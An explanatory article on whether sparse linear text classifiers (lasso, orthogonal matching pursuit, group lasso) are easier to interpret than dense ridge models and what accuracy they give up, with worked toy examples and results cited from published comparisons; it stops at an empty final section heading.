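# Sparse linear text classifiers: are they easier to interpret than dense ones, and what do they cost in accuracy?

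## What is a linear text classifier, and what makes one sparse or dense?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a document to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam for an email, or positive or negative for a film review. A linear text classifier stores a number, called a weight, for each word in its vocabulary. It adds up the weights of the words in the document and picks a class according to whether the total is high or low. Linear classifiers became common in language processing in the 1990s. They train in seconds on an ordinary computer, and anyone can inspect their weights to see which words count towards which class.

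Even a small collection of documents contains tens of thousands of distinct words, and ordinary training gives nearly all of them a nonzero weight. A model is dense if all or nearly all of its weights are nonzero. In a sparse model, most weights are exactly zero, which can leave a list of only a few hundred words with nonzero weights. People use sparse models in the hope that the shorter list will be easier to understand. Whether it is depends partly on how these classifiers work.

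### From a document to a probability

The usual input is a bag of words, a row of numbers giving how often each word in the vocabulary occurs in the document. Each number is a feature, meaning an input to the classifier. *Feature extraction*, a chapter in the manual of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, gives an example with four short documents that contain nine distinct words in total, so each document becomes a row of nine counts. The rows don't record word order, so "This is the first document" and "Is this the first document?" become identical, and a classifier that uses only these rows can't tell them apart. The rows also leave out words that never occurred in the training documents, so a new document made up entirely of such words becomes a row of zeros.

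Counting pairs of adjacent words as well as single words recovers some of the word order, but it lengthens the row from 9 entries to 21 in the same example. Many systems also use tf–idf, which multiplies each count by a factor that is larger for rarer words. This rescales the nonzero entries and leaves the zeros unchanged.

The classifier multiplies each count x by the weight w for that word and adds the results, together with a constant b, the bias:

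z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

A positive weight is evidence for the class in question and a negative weight is evidence against it. The score z can be any number, so a further step, the logistic function, squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

This model, called logistic regression, treats the result p as the probability that the document belongs to the class. A score of zero gives p = 0.5, the usual cutoff between yes and no.

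A classifier trained to detect positive sentiment might score the review "Great cast and great music, but a dull plot" using the following invented weights.

| Word | Count | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 2 | +1.20 | +2.40 |
| music | 1 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| cast | 1 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| and | 1 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| a | 1 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| but | 1 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| plot | 1 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
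| dull | 1 | −1.50 | −1.50 |
| (bias) | | | +0.10 |
| Total score | | | +0.90 |

A score of 0.90 gives p = 0.71, so the classifier labels the review positive. Every step of this calculation can be inspected. Dense models typically have small weights like those on "and" and "a", which have no obvious meaning but still count toward the score.

### How training sets the weights, and how it goes wrong

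Training needs documents whose correct class is already known, and a measure of how badly the model does on them. The standard measure is log loss. With y = 1 for a positive document and y = 0 for a negative one, the loss on a document is

−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

which is just the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. If the review above really is positive, the loss is −ln 0.71, or about 0.34. If the reviewer in fact hated the film, it is −ln 0.29, or about 1.24. A confident wrong answer costs far more than a hesitant one, and training looks for the weights that make the total over all training documents as small as possible.

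It does so in small steps, each of which moves every weight a little way against the slope of the loss. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), derives the slope for each weight as (p − y) times the word's count, which is the error on the document multiplied by how often the word occurs in it. Suppose all weights start at zero, the step size is 0.1, and the first training document is the review above, labelled positive. The model gives p = 0.5, so the error is −0.5. The weight for "great", which occurs twice, rises to 0.1, and the weight of every other word in the review, including "dull", rises to 0.05. The weight for "dull" falls below zero only later, when negative reviews containing it turn up. Repeating such steps leads towards the best weights for the training documents, because the loss has no false low points in which the procedure could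 get stuck.

The weights that best fit the training documents may work poorly on other documents. "Dull" gets a sensible weight because it appears in many reviews, so the effect of an unusual one is offset by the others. But a large part of any vocabulary consists of words that occur in only one or two documents. If an actor's surname appears in a single review, and that review is positive, every training step involving the surname raises its weight and none lowers it. The model then treats the surname as evidence of a positive review. This is called overfitting, because the weights reflect accidents of the training set along with real patterns.

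Text classifiers are prone to overfitting because there are many more words than training documents. *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit for Text Classification* (Skianis, Tziortziotis and Vazirgiannis, 2018) compared methods on ten two-class tasks with 863 to 1,600 training documents each and vocabularies of 9,248 to 43,800 words. With roughly 1,000 documents and 20,000 words, a linear classifier has twenty weights per document, so some setting of the weights will almost always classify every training document correctly, even if the labels were random. A perfect score on the training set is therefore no evidence that the model has learned anything about the classes. Log loss alone also has no minimum in this case, because once every training document is classified correctly, doubling all the weights moves every probability closer to 0 or 1 and lowers the loss again.

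Regularisation deals with this by charging for the weights. Training now minimises

total log loss + λ × penalty

where λ (lambda) sets how heavily the penalty counts. In ridge, the most common version, the penalty is the sum of the squared weights. A large weight now has to pay for itself by reducing the loss on enough documents, which a surname in one review cannot do. Squaring also makes it cheaper to share weight among words that occur together. A single weight of 2 costs 4, while two weights of 1 cost 2 between them, so if "orbit" and "shuttle" tend to appear in the same posts, ridge gives some weight to each. The value of λ comes from trial and error: Skianis and colleagues tried five settings from 0.01 to 100 and kept the one that gave the highest accuracy on a separate set of development documents.

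Ridge shrinks weights but almost never removes them, and the formula for the slope shows why. At the best setting, the pull of the data on each weight exactly balances the pull of the penalty, which works out as

w = (1 / 2λ) × sum over documents of (y − p) × count

The weight can be exactly zero only if the errors on all the documents containing the word cancel exactly. The surname appears in just one document, so no other error can cancel that one. If λ is 1 and the model gives that positive review a probability of 0.9, the surname's weight is (1 − 0.9)/2, or 0.05. That is too small to do much harm, but it is not zero. Ridge kept 100% of the vocabulary in all ten tasks of Skianis and colleagues. *Linguistic Structured Sparsity in Text Categorization* (Yogatama and Smith, 2014), an earlier comparison that included several of the same collections, reports the same result for all eight of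 its tasks.

Ridge is the standard dense model, so it is the natural one to compare sparse models with. It also classifies better than a model with no penalty, though by less than the ratio of words to documents might suggest. Skianis and colleagues trained both to tell posts about medicine from posts about space. The unregularised model classified 94.6% of the test posts correctly, and ridge 95.4%. Ridge did better on all ten of their tasks, by 0.1 to 2.3 percentage points. That consistency is more persuasive than some of the individual gaps, because the test sets for film and product reviews held only 200 documents each, so half a point is one review.

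Setting weights to exactly zero requires a different penalty, such as the lasso's sum of absolute weights, or a procedure that adds words one at a time, such as orthogonal matching pursuit.

### Two ways to count the words

"Sparse" can describe documents as well as models, and confusing the two senses makes dense models look harder to read than they are. scikit-learn's *The 20 newsgroups text dataset* describes a sample of 2,034 posts from four online discussion groups. The posts contain 34,118 distinct words, but the average post contains only 159 of them. If each post is stored as a row of word counts, more than 99.5% of the average row is zeros. A weight multiplied by a count of zero adds nothing to the score, so a dense model with 34,118 weights uses about 159 of them to score the average post.

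A feature is active in the model if its word has a nonzero weight, and active in a document if that word also occurs there. A dense model trained on this sample has 34,118 active features, of which an average of 159 are active in a given document. Someone who wants to know everything the model could respond to has to look at all 34,118, but to see why it put one particular post in the space group, they only need the words active in that post, a long list that fits on a page or two.

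Even 159 may be too high an estimate of the work. Martens and Provost's *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* defines an explanation of a decision as a minimal set of words whose removal from the document would change its class. For a linear model, such a set is easy to find by ranking the document's words by weight times value and deleting from the top until the class changes. In the film review above, deleting "great" takes the score from 0.90 to −1.50, so the explanation is that one word. Martens and Provost applied the idea to 25,706 web pages, half of them with adult content, which a firm needed to identify so that advertisers could avoid it. Their linear model, a support vector machine, had a vocabulary of 73,730 words and classified 96.2% of the test pages correctly. A support vector machine computes the same kind of weighted sum as logistic regression but is trained on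 a different loss. The explanations typically contained about a dozen words.

The same model was much harder to understand as a whole. Martens and Provost ranked its words by weight and found that a list of the top words needed more than 2,000 entries before it contained an explanation for even half of the test pages. The word "porn" appeared only after the first 700 words, and "xxx" only after the first 10,000. Different pages get their label for different reasons, so a list of top words leaves most of those reasons out.

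A dense model can already give a brief reason for a single decision, which weakens one argument for sparse models. But that reason can't also be complete, because the dozen words that would flip the decision leave out all the others that moved the score. Suppose a sparse version of the film classifier kept only "great" and "dull", with the same weights and bias as before (real training would adjust them). The review would score 2.40 − 1.50 + 0.10 = 1.00, for a probability of 0.73 instead of 0.71. The class and the one-word explanation stay the same, but the full calculation now uses two words instead of eight, so a reader can check it in their head.

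On the newsgroup sample, a model that kept 1% of the vocabulary would have about 340 words, which someone could read in a few minutes. If those words were no more common than the rest, an average post would contain one or two of them. The real number would probably be higher, because words that occur in only a couple of training posts do little to reduce the loss and so are unlikely to be kept. Some posts might still contain none of the kept words, and those posts would all get the same score, the bias.

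This is one way a short list can lower accuracy, sometimes by enough to matter. On the medicine and space posts, the lasso model of Skianis and colleagues kept 1% of the words, roughly 260 out of 25,787, and classified 91.6% of the test posts correctly, compared with 95.4% for ridge. That is about 30 more mistakes in 790 posts. It is less certain that sparsity makes a model easier to interpret. Yogatama and Smith call exact zeros attractive for efficiency "and (perhaps) interpretability". The "perhaps" is justified because the number of nonzero weights measures the length of a list and doesn't directly measure what a person learns from reading it. One more direct test is simulatability, or how well a person can predict the model's output.

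The question is whether a shorter list of words makes a classifier, or its individual decisions, easier for people to understand, and how much it reduces accuracy.

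## How do the lasso and orthogonal matching pursuit choose words?

To produce a short word list, a training procedure must either push most weights to exactly zero or leave most words out from the start. The lasso pushes weights to zero by penalizing their absolute size. Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) starts with an empty list and adds one word at a time until the list reaches a set length. Both methods rely on the same score for each word, and eight invented documents are enough to show how each method uses it.

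Documents 1 to 4 are about space and are labeled +1. Documents 5 to 8 are about medicine and are labeled −1. The classifier can use four words as features, and none occurs more than once in a document.

| Word | Documents that contain it | Score at the start |
|---|---|---|
| space | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| orbit | 1, 2 | 2 |
| doctor | 5, 6 | −2 |
| launch | 4 | 1 |

To keep the arithmetic short, the model has no bias, and its prediction for a document is the sum of the weights of the document's words. A document's residual is its label minus its prediction, and the loss is half the sum of the squared residuals. A word's score is the sum of the residuals of the documents that contain it, which is the rate at which the loss falls as the word's weight rises. If the score is negative, lowering the weight reduces the loss. All weights start at zero, so the first residuals are the labels, and "space"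 scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.

### Why the lasso produces exact zeros

Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, introduced the method, whose name stands for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator". For a text classifier with log loss, training minimises

total log loss + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Tibshirani's version limits the sum of the absolute weights instead of penalizing it. The two forms give the same models, with a tighter limit corresponding to a larger λ.

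The ridge penalty pulls a weight toward zero less strongly as the weight shrinks, so ridge weights end up small but not zero. The lasso penalty pulls with strength λ however small the weight is, so a word whose score never exceeds λ keeps a weight of exactly zero.

In the eight documents with λ = 1, giving "space" a weight of w leaves a residual of 1 − w in each of three documents, for a score of 3(1 − w). The lasso raises the weight until this score falls to 1, at w = 2/3. The same reasoning gives "doctor" a weight of −1/2. "Launch" has a score of 1, which only equals λ, so its weight stays at zero. "Orbit" started with a score of 2, but "space" has reduced the residuals of documents 1 and 2 to 1/3 each. The score of "orbit" is now 2/3, which is below λ, so its weight also stays at zero.

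The same rule applies to log loss, where the residual is the label (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability. Every residual is below 1 in absolute value, so a word's score is always smaller than its total count in the training documents. With λ = 1, the lasso therefore gives zero weight to an actor's surname that occurs once in one review, whereas ridge would give it a small nonzero weight. With λ = 10, the lasso gives zero weight to every word that occurs ten times or fewer.

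Tibshirani uses a picture of a model with two weights to explain why the lasso sets some weights to zero. The lasso limits |w₁| + |w₂|, which confines the weights to a square standing on one corner, while ridge limits w₁² + w₂², which confines them to a disc. Lines of equal loss form ellipses around the unpenalised solution, and the trained model sits where a growing ellipse first touches the permitted region. An ellipse often meets the square at a corner, where one weight is zero. A disc has no corners, so ridge rarely produces a zero.

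### How the penalty sets the number of words

Lowering λ lets in more words. On the eight documents, the lasso gives these weights:

| λ | space | orbit | doctor | launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | −1/2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5/6 | 0 | −3/4 | 1/2 |
| close to 0 | about 1 | 0 | about −1 | about 1 |

The lasso selects no words when λ is above 3, the largest starting score. Once "space" has a nonzero weight, each document that contains it has a residual of λ/3. "Orbit" occurs in two of those documents, so its score is 2λ/3. The lasso never selects "orbit" because this score is always below the penalty λ.

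Elenberg, Khanna and colleagues (2016) point out in *Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity* that a penalty controls the number of features only implicitly, while a greedy method lets the user set it directly. So someone who wants a lasso model with 300 words has to train at several values of λ and see how many words each one keeps. In practice, people usually choose λ for accuracy and accept however many words result. When two settings were equally accurate, Skianis and colleagues chose the model with fewer words.

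### Shrinkage

The penalty that removes words also shrinks the weights of the words that remain. "Space" and "doctor" are equally reliable in the eight documents, since each occurs only in documents of one class. Least squares would give them weights of 1 and −1. The lasso at λ = 1 gives 2/3 and −1/2, so "doctor" looks like weaker evidence than "space" only because it is rarer. Each weight shrinks by λ divided by the number of documents containing the word, so rare words lose the most, and differences between lasso weights partly reflect word frequency.

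Shrinkage can give two models different weights even when they use the same inputs. Tibshirani predicted the level of a prostate protein from eight clinical measurements. The lasso and an exhaustive search for the best subset kept the same three measurements. Compared with the full eight-variable model, the search tended to give these three larger weights, and the lasso gave them smaller ones. Shrinkage can also help by reducing overfitting, as it does in ridge regression.

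Zou and Hastie's elastic net adds the lasso and ridge penalties together, each with its own strength. The absolute-value part still sets some weights to exactly zero, and the squared part spreads weight over words that occur together, as ridge does. In the eight-document example, with a penalty of half the sum of absolute weights plus half the sum of squared weights, "space" gets a weight of 0.56 and "orbit" gets 0.13. The lasso alone excludes "orbit" at every setting. However, the elastic net keeps more words than the lasso and has a second strength to tune.

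### From matching pursuit to OMP

The greedy approach comes from signal processing. In *Matching pursuits with time-frequency dictionaries*, Mallat and Zhang (1993) described how to build a signal from a large, redundant collection of waveforms, which they called a dictionary. Matching pursuit finds the waveform that correlates most strongly with the signal, subtracts that waveform's contribution, and repeats the search on what remains. For a text classifier, the signal corresponds to the column of labels and each waveform to the column of counts for one word.

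Matching pursuit changes a weight it has already set only if it chooses the same waveform again. Pati, Rezaiifar and Krishnaprasad (1993) showed in *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* that, after any finite number of steps, the result may therefore be worse than the best combination of the waveforms already chosen. Their method refits all the chosen weights after each addition. The new residual then has zero correlation with every chosen waveform, which is why the method is called "orthogonal". Matching pursuit guarantees this only for the latest waveform.

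The refit adds computation to each step, and whether it reduces the total depends on the signal. Pati and colleagues tested OMP and matching pursuit on a dictionary of 351 waveforms. For one signal, OMP needed fewer steps but three to eight times as much computation to reach a given error. For another, which was an exact combination of three waveforms, OMP found the combination in three steps, and matching pursuit took about twenty times as much computation as OMP.

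On the eight documents, OMP proceeds as follows, starting from a total squared error of 8.

| Step | Scores before the step (space, orbit, doctor, launch) | Word added | Weight | Squared error afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, −2, 1 | space | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 0, 0, −2, 1 | doctor | −1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | launch | 1 | 2 |

The first step brings the residuals of documents 1, 2 and 3 to zero. "Orbit" occurs only in documents 1 and 2, so its score drops from 2 to 0, and "launch" overtakes it. After the third step every score is zero and OMP stops. The remaining error of 2 comes from documents 7 and 8, which contain none of the four words.

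Ranking the words separately would have produced a worse list. The top three by starting score are "space", "orbit" and "doctor", with "launch" last. Refitting with those three words gives "orbit" a weight of zero, leaves document 4 unexplained, and ends with an error of 3 instead of 2. Elenberg and colleagues call separate ranking the "oblivious" algorithm because it ignores redundancy between features.

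"Orbit" is informative but redundant here. It occurs only in documents about space, and a person asked to name space words might well list it. It is missing from the list only because "space" was selected first. However, for a new document that contains "orbit" but none of the other three words, OMP and the lasso both predict 0, a tie between the classes. Ridge, with a penalty of half the sum of squared weights, gives "orbit" a weight of 0.25 and predicts the space class.

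The lasso and OMP chose words in the same order in this example, and a general result helps explain why. In *Performance of ℓ1 Regularization for Sparse Convex Optimization*, Axiotis and Yasuda (2023) proved that when the lasso penalty is just weak enough to admit a single feature, that feature is one with the largest score. Exempting each selected feature from the penalty and repeating the procedure selects the same features as OMP. The ordinary lasso keeps penalizing words it has already selected, so part of what those words could explain stays in the residuals and affects which words enter later.

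### Logistic-OMP, line by line

OMP, as Pati and colleagues described it, minimises squared error. Skianis and colleagues adapted it to text classification with logistic regression and called their algorithm Logistic-OMP. It builds on *Group Orthogonal Matching Pursuit for Logistic Regression* (Lozano, Swirszcz and Abe, 2011), which extended a group version of OMP to logistic regression. Logistic-OMP takes the word counts, the labels, a budget K, a tolerance ε and a ridge strength λ.

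1. Start with an empty list, and set each document's residual to its label, +1 or −1.
2. For each word not on the list, multiply its count in each document by that document's residual, add up the products and drop the sign. The result is the word's score.
3. If the highest score is no greater than ε, stop.
4. Otherwise add the word with the highest score to the list.
5. Train a logistic regression on the listed words only, minimising log loss plus λ times the sum of squared weights. All other weights stay at zero.
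6. Set each document's residual to its predicted probability minus its label, now written as 1 or 0.
7. Go back to scoring, until the list holds K words.

Scoring words by their correlation with the residual is the right calculation for log loss as well as for squared error. As in ordinary training, the slope of the loss with respect to a word's weight, also called the gradient, is (p − y) times the word's count, summed over documents. Since p − y is the residual that the algorithm computes after each refit, a word's score is the size of its gradient. Elenberg and colleagues make the same point about loss functions in general, where the gradient plays the role that the residual plays in linear regression.

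The first round uses the labels instead of p − y, which gives the same ranking of words. All weights are zero at that point, so every predicted probability is 0.5, and p − y is −0.5 for one class and +0.5 for the other. The labels are these values multiplied by −2.

The refit needs the ridge term because "space" occurs only in positive documents, so with log loss alone its weight would grow without limit. With λ = 0.1, one of the settings Skianis and colleagues tried, the weight is about 1.92, and the model gives documents 1 to 3 a probability of 0.87. The next scores, ignoring signs, are 1 for "doctor", 0.5 for "launch" and 0.26 for "orbit". The words are selected in the same order as before, but the score for "orbit" is no longer exactly zero, and it would enter fourth if the budget allowed.

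"Space" still has a score of 0.38 after the refit, higher than the score of "orbit", because the ridge term keeps its weight from reaching the best-fitting value. In the original OMP, a chosen feature has a score of zero after the refit and can't be chosen again, but Logistic-OMP has to explicitly exclude the words it has already chosen.

Skianis and colleagues set ε to zero, so in practice the algorithm stops when it reaches the budget of K words. (Read literally, their loop condition allows one more word than K, but they describe it as stopping at K.) They allowed up to 2,000 words. Each list extends the one before it, so a single run for a given λ also produces every shorter list, and the best length can then be chosen using development documents.

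Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) refits the model only once per step. Forward stepwise selection, a more thorough greedy method, refits the model with each candidate word in turn and keeps the word that lowers the loss most. On the medicine and space posts, which have 25,787 candidate words, it would take more than 25,000 refits to choose the first word. On posts about IBM and Mac hardware, Skianis and colleagues report that OMP trained in 4 seconds once its settings were fixed, compared with 7 seconds for the lasso, 1.4 for ridge and 0.8 for the elastic net.

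### The advantage of frequent words

A score that multiplies residuals by raw counts grows with a word's frequency, even if the word does little to distinguish the classes. Suppose "of" occurs ten times in each of documents 1 to 4 and nine times in each of documents 5 to 8. Its starting score is 40 − 36 = 4, so OMP would choose it ahead of "space". But adding "of" at its best weight, about 0.006, lowers the squared error only from 8 to 7.98, while adding "space" would have lowered it to 5.

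Pati and colleagues avoid this by assuming that every feature column has length 1. Dividing a column by the square root of the sum of its squared entries gives it this length. The score of "of" then falls from 4 to 0.15, while the score of "space" falls only from 3 to 1.73. Logistic-OMP has no such step, and Skianis and colleagues describe its inputs simply as word frequencies. It may therefore use some of its budget on common words with little bearing on the class. These words would get small weights, so they wouldn't appear in a list of the largest weights.

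Frequency matters in the lasso too. A common word can change many predictions with a small weight, and the penalty depends only on the size of the weight. Tibshirani scaled all inputs to have the same variance before training. In text, this reduces the penalty for using rare words, which helps when they are informative and does harm when they are associated with the label only by accident, like the surname.

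Yan and Bien (2018), in *Rare Feature Selection in High Dimensions*, predicted hotel ratings from the adjectives in more than 200,000 TripAdvisor reviews. Over 95% of the 7,787 adjectives occurred in fewer than 5% of the reviews. Some of these rare words, such as "ghastly", are plainly informative, but Yan and Bien found that the lasso fails to select highly predictive words if they are too rare. They propose adding the counts of words with similar meanings, such as "horrid", "hideous" and "awful", so that the combined feature is common enough to select. Rescaling alone can't replace this, because a word that occurs only a few times provides little evidence about its proper weight on any scale.

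### What greedy selection cannot undo

A small change to the eight documents shows the main weakness of OMP. Suppose "launch" occurs in document 3 as well as document 4. "Orbit" and "launch" now cover the four space documents exactly, two each, and with "doctor" they form the best three-word list, with a squared error of 2.

OMP doesn't find it. "Space" still has the highest starting score, so OMP chooses it first, then "doctor" and then "launch". The refit after "launch" lowers the weight of "space" from 1 to 0.8 and sets "launch" to 0.6, for an error of 2.4. (Plain matching pursuit would leave "space" at 1 and set "launch" to 0.5, for an error of 2.5, and would have to return to "space" on its next step.) If the budget allows a fourth word, OMP adds "orbit", and the refit gives "orbit" and "launch" weights of 1 and "space" a weight of 0. These weights are right, but "space" still takes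 up a place on the list. In Logistic-OMP, the ridge term would normally leave "space" with a small nonzero weight, so it would also remain an active feature.

The lasso doesn't add words in a fixed order, because it recalculates all the weights for each value of λ. On the altered documents, the weight of "space" rises to 2/3 as λ falls to 2/3, then declines as the weight of "orbit" grows. At λ = 0.1, "space" has a weight of 0.1, "orbit" 0.85 and "launch" 0.9. The weight of "space" reaches zero only when λ is zero, so the lasso doesn't find the best three words at any setting either. Axiotis and Yasuda also analyse a version of OMP with replacement, which can swap a chosen feature for a better one but needs more computation.

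### Why not search for the best list?

The most direct approach is to try every list of K words and keep the one with the lowest loss. The medicine and space vocabulary has 25,787 words, which can form about 2.9 trillion lists of three words and about 4 × 10³⁷ lists of ten. Smarter search methods can skip many of these lists, but Tibshirani noted in 1996 that people generally considered best-subset regression impractical for more than 30 inputs.

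Natarajan (1995), in *Sparse approximate solutions to linear systems*, studied the equivalent problem of finding the fewest nonzero weights that bring the squared error below a given level. This problem is NP-hard, which means that a method that solved every case in time polynomial in the input size could also be used to solve a huge class of problems for which nobody knows a polynomial-time method.

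The exact cover problem shows why choosing the best words is hard. Suppose 300 documents are all labelled +1, every word in the vocabulary occurs in exactly three of them, and we want 100 words that predict every label perfectly. Each document must contain at least one chosen word, and 100 words have only 300 occurrences between them, so no two chosen words can share a document. We therefore need 100 words whose sets of three documents cover the whole collection without overlapping. This problem, for collections of any size, is NP-hard. Scoring the words one by one doesn't help, because every word starts with the same score of 3 and whether it belongs in the list depends on which other words are chosen.

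The search is still NP-hard when a fixed penalty per word replaces the budget. *NP-hardness of ℓ0 minimization problems*, by Nguyen, Soussen and colleagues, gives a new proof of this, adapted from Natarajan's construction. These results concern the worst case, and the search may be much easier for a particular collection of documents, but they explain why people settle for approximations. In *Adaptive time-frequency decompositions*, Davis, Mallat and Zhang (1994) present matching pursuit as a greedy substitute for an optimal search that is NP-hard.

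The best list of K features improves the fit over a model whose weights are all zero. Elenberg and colleagues proved that OMP, also limited to K features, achieves at least a fraction 1 − e^(−m/M) of that improvement. Here m and M are the smallest and largest curvature of the loss over models with few features. Since m/M is at most 1, the guaranteed fraction is at most 63%. OMP often does better than this. On the altered eight documents, for example, it achieves 5.6 of a possible 6, or 93%. The bound on the fit doesn't guarantee that OMP picks the right words, but Tropp's *Greed is Good* gives a sufficient condition for that.

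Redundant words weaken the guarantee. If two words have identical counts in every training document, raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged. The loss is then flat in that direction, so m and the guaranteed fraction are both zero. Such pairs are common in text, because any two words that each occur only once, in the same document, have identical counts. The ridge term in Logistic-OMP restores some curvature, which makes the guaranteed fraction positive for the penalised loss, but it can't help the algorithm choose between the two words. Their scores are equal at every step, so the choice depends on how the program breaks ties.

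## How do group methods choose words, and why do they keep more?

The lasso and OMP select words individually. In the eight documents, both left out "orbit" because "space" already covered the documents that contain it. A group method keeps or drops a whole set of related words. If the user groups "space", "orbit" and "launch" in advance, the model includes either all three or none. In *Group Lasso with Overlaps*, Obozinski, Jacob and Vert (2011) argue for selecting genes in groups when predicting the course of breast cancer from gene activity. Such data are often too noisy to show exactly which genes matter, but a set of genes involved in the same biological process may be easier to identify. Words that tend to occur together, such as "orbit" and "shuttle", pose a similar problem.

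### The group lasso

The group lasso minimises

total loss + λ × (s₁‖w₁‖ + s₂‖w₂‖ + … )

Here w₁ stands for all the weights in the first group, and ‖w₁‖ is their length, the square root of the sum of their squares. s₁ sets how heavily the penalty counts for that group. Martins, Smith and colleagues point out in *Structured Sparsity in Structured Prediction* that the lasso and ridge are the two extremes of grouping. If every word forms its own group, each length is the absolute value of a single weight, and the penalty is the lasso's. If all words form a single group, the penalty leads to the same models as ridge, but at different values of λ.

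Between these extremes, the penalty acts like the lasso on groups and like ridge on the words inside them. Moving a group away from zero adds λs to the penalty for each unit of length, however small the move, so the group stays at zero unless the length of its list of word scores exceeds λs. Once the group is in the model, the penalty pushes each weight w toward zero with strength λsw/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the whole group. This push weakens as w shrinks, so a single weight inside a kept group almost never reaches zero.

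Suppose that, in the eight documents, "space", "orbit" and "launch" form one group and "doctor" forms another. The first group's starting scores are 3, 2 and 1, so the vector of scores has length √14, or about 3.74. With λ and both group factors set to 1, this is well above the threshold of 1, so the group enters the model.

| Method | space | orbit | launch | doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso, λ = 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
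| Group lasso, λ = 1 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.43 | −0.50 |
| Group penalty of 0.25 plus lasso penalty of 0.5 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.39 | −0.63 |

The group lasso has four active features and the lasso has two, because the group adds "launch" and "orbit". One benefit is that a new document that contains "orbit" and none of the other words gets a positive score instead of a tie.

This rule unfairly favors large groups. Ten useless words that each score 1 by chance have a combined length of 3.16, more than one good word with a score of 3. Martins and colleagues therefore advise a larger penalty for larger groups, and Yogatama and Smith multiply each group's penalty by the square root of its size.

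The last row of the table shows the sparse group lasso, which adds an ordinary lasso penalty on every word. It can drop whole groups and also single words from the groups it keeps, as it does here with "orbit".

Overlapping groups behave less intuitively. Suppose "launch" belongs to the spaceflight group and also to a business group with "product" and "sales". If training sets the business group to zero, "launch" gets a weight of zero too, and the spaceflight group is kept without it. Obozinski and colleagues explain that the penalty works by removing groups, so a word is kept only if every group that contains it is kept. They propose an alternative, the latent group lasso, which splits each word's weight into one part per group and penalises the parts. A word is then kept if any of its groups is, and the kept words form complete groups. The text classifiers below use the first penalty.

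### Where the groups come from

Researchers have built groups of words from grammar, topics and patterns of co-occurrence because, unlike for genes, there are no published lists of which words work together.

Yogatama and Smith (2014), in *Making the Most of Bag of Words*, made one group for every sentence in the training documents, reasoning that a few sentences often decide a document's class. Their follow-up paper used a parse tree to divide each sentence into nested grammatical units and made each unit a group. "The actors are fantastic." produces nine groups: the whole sentence, "the actors", "are fantastic" with and without the full stop, and each of the five tokens alone. Because the groups are nested, a phrase can have nonzero weights only if every larger phrase around it does.

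The same paper built groups using two methods that sort words automatically. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) finds topics, which are sets of words that tend to occur in the same documents. The ten most probable words in each topic became a group. Brown clustering arranges words in a tree based on which words appear next to them, and each branching point became a group containing all the words below it.

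*Regularizing Text Categorization with Clusters of Words* (Skianis, Rousseau and Vazirgiannis, 2016) adds three more sources of word groups. The first is latent semantic indexing (LSI), an older method that finds topics by matrix factorisation. The second is a graph that links words occurring close together, which an algorithm divides into communities. The third is word2vec, which represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words of similar meaning. The paper clusters the words using these lists and adds the five or ten nearest neighbours of each word in a cluster, so these groups overlap.

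The table gives the number of groups for the posts about medicine and space, and the training time after the settings were fixed. The Brown count comes from Yogatama and Smith, who prepared the posts slightly differently, and the other figures come from Skianis and colleagues.

| Source of groups | One group contains | Groups | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | the words of one training sentence | up to 16,411 | 76 s |
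| Parse trees | the words of one phrase | several per sentence | not given |
| LDA topics | a topic's ten most probable words | 1,000 | 15 s |
| Brown clusters | all words below one point in the tree | 5,775 | not given |
| LSI topics | ten words per topic | 1,000 | 11 s |
| Graph communities | words that occur near each other | 79 | 12 s |
| word2vec clusters | words with similar meanings | 691 | 19 s |

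The lasso took 10 seconds on these posts, and ridge took 1.6 seconds. Group methods also need time to build the groups. For word2vec, clustering the vectors took 15 minutes, and matching the clusters to each collection's vocabulary took another 20.

### Training with overlapping groups

If no word belongs to two groups, a simple rule applies the penalty. If the length of a group's weights is at or below a threshold, they all become zero. Otherwise, the length shrinks by the threshold and the weights keep their proportions. For example, weights of 0.3 and 0.4 have a length of 0.5. A threshold of 0.6 sets both to zero, while a threshold of 0.2 reduces the length to 0.3 and the weights to 0.18 and 0.24.

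The rule fails when groups share words, because shortening one group also changes the others. Liu and Ye (2010), in *Fast Overlapping Group Lasso*, call the resulting problem "much more challenging to solve". Yogatama and Smith avoid this difficulty by giving each group its own copy of its words' weights. The copies don't overlap, so the rule works on them. The alternating directions method of multipliers (ADMM) then repeats three steps to bring the copies into agreement with the real weights.

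1. Refit the real weights. This step minimises log loss, plus the lasso penalty on single words, plus a squared penalty for differing from the copies.
2. Update the copies one group at a time. Take the group's current real weights, correct them for past disagreement, and apply the threshold rule. The threshold is λs/ρ, where ρ (rho) sets how strongly the method enforces agreement.
3. Add the remaining disagreement, multiplied by ρ, to a running total, which supplies the correction in the next round.

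With 1,000 LDA topics of ten words each, the method maintains 10,000 copies of word weights. When the groups are sentences, it needs a copy of a word's weight for every training sentence that contains the word. Yogatama and Smith stop training when the real weights change by less than one part in a thousand, or after 100 rounds.

Stopping after a limited number of rounds can make the word list longer, because a word in a dropped group may keep a tiny weight rather than zero. The threshold rule produces exact zeros only in the copies of the weights. The classifier uses the real weights, which only the lasso penalty sets to exactly zero. Yogatama and Smith report that most weights in dropped groups are "near zero". These words hardly affect a prediction, but they still count as active features.

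### Why the models stay large

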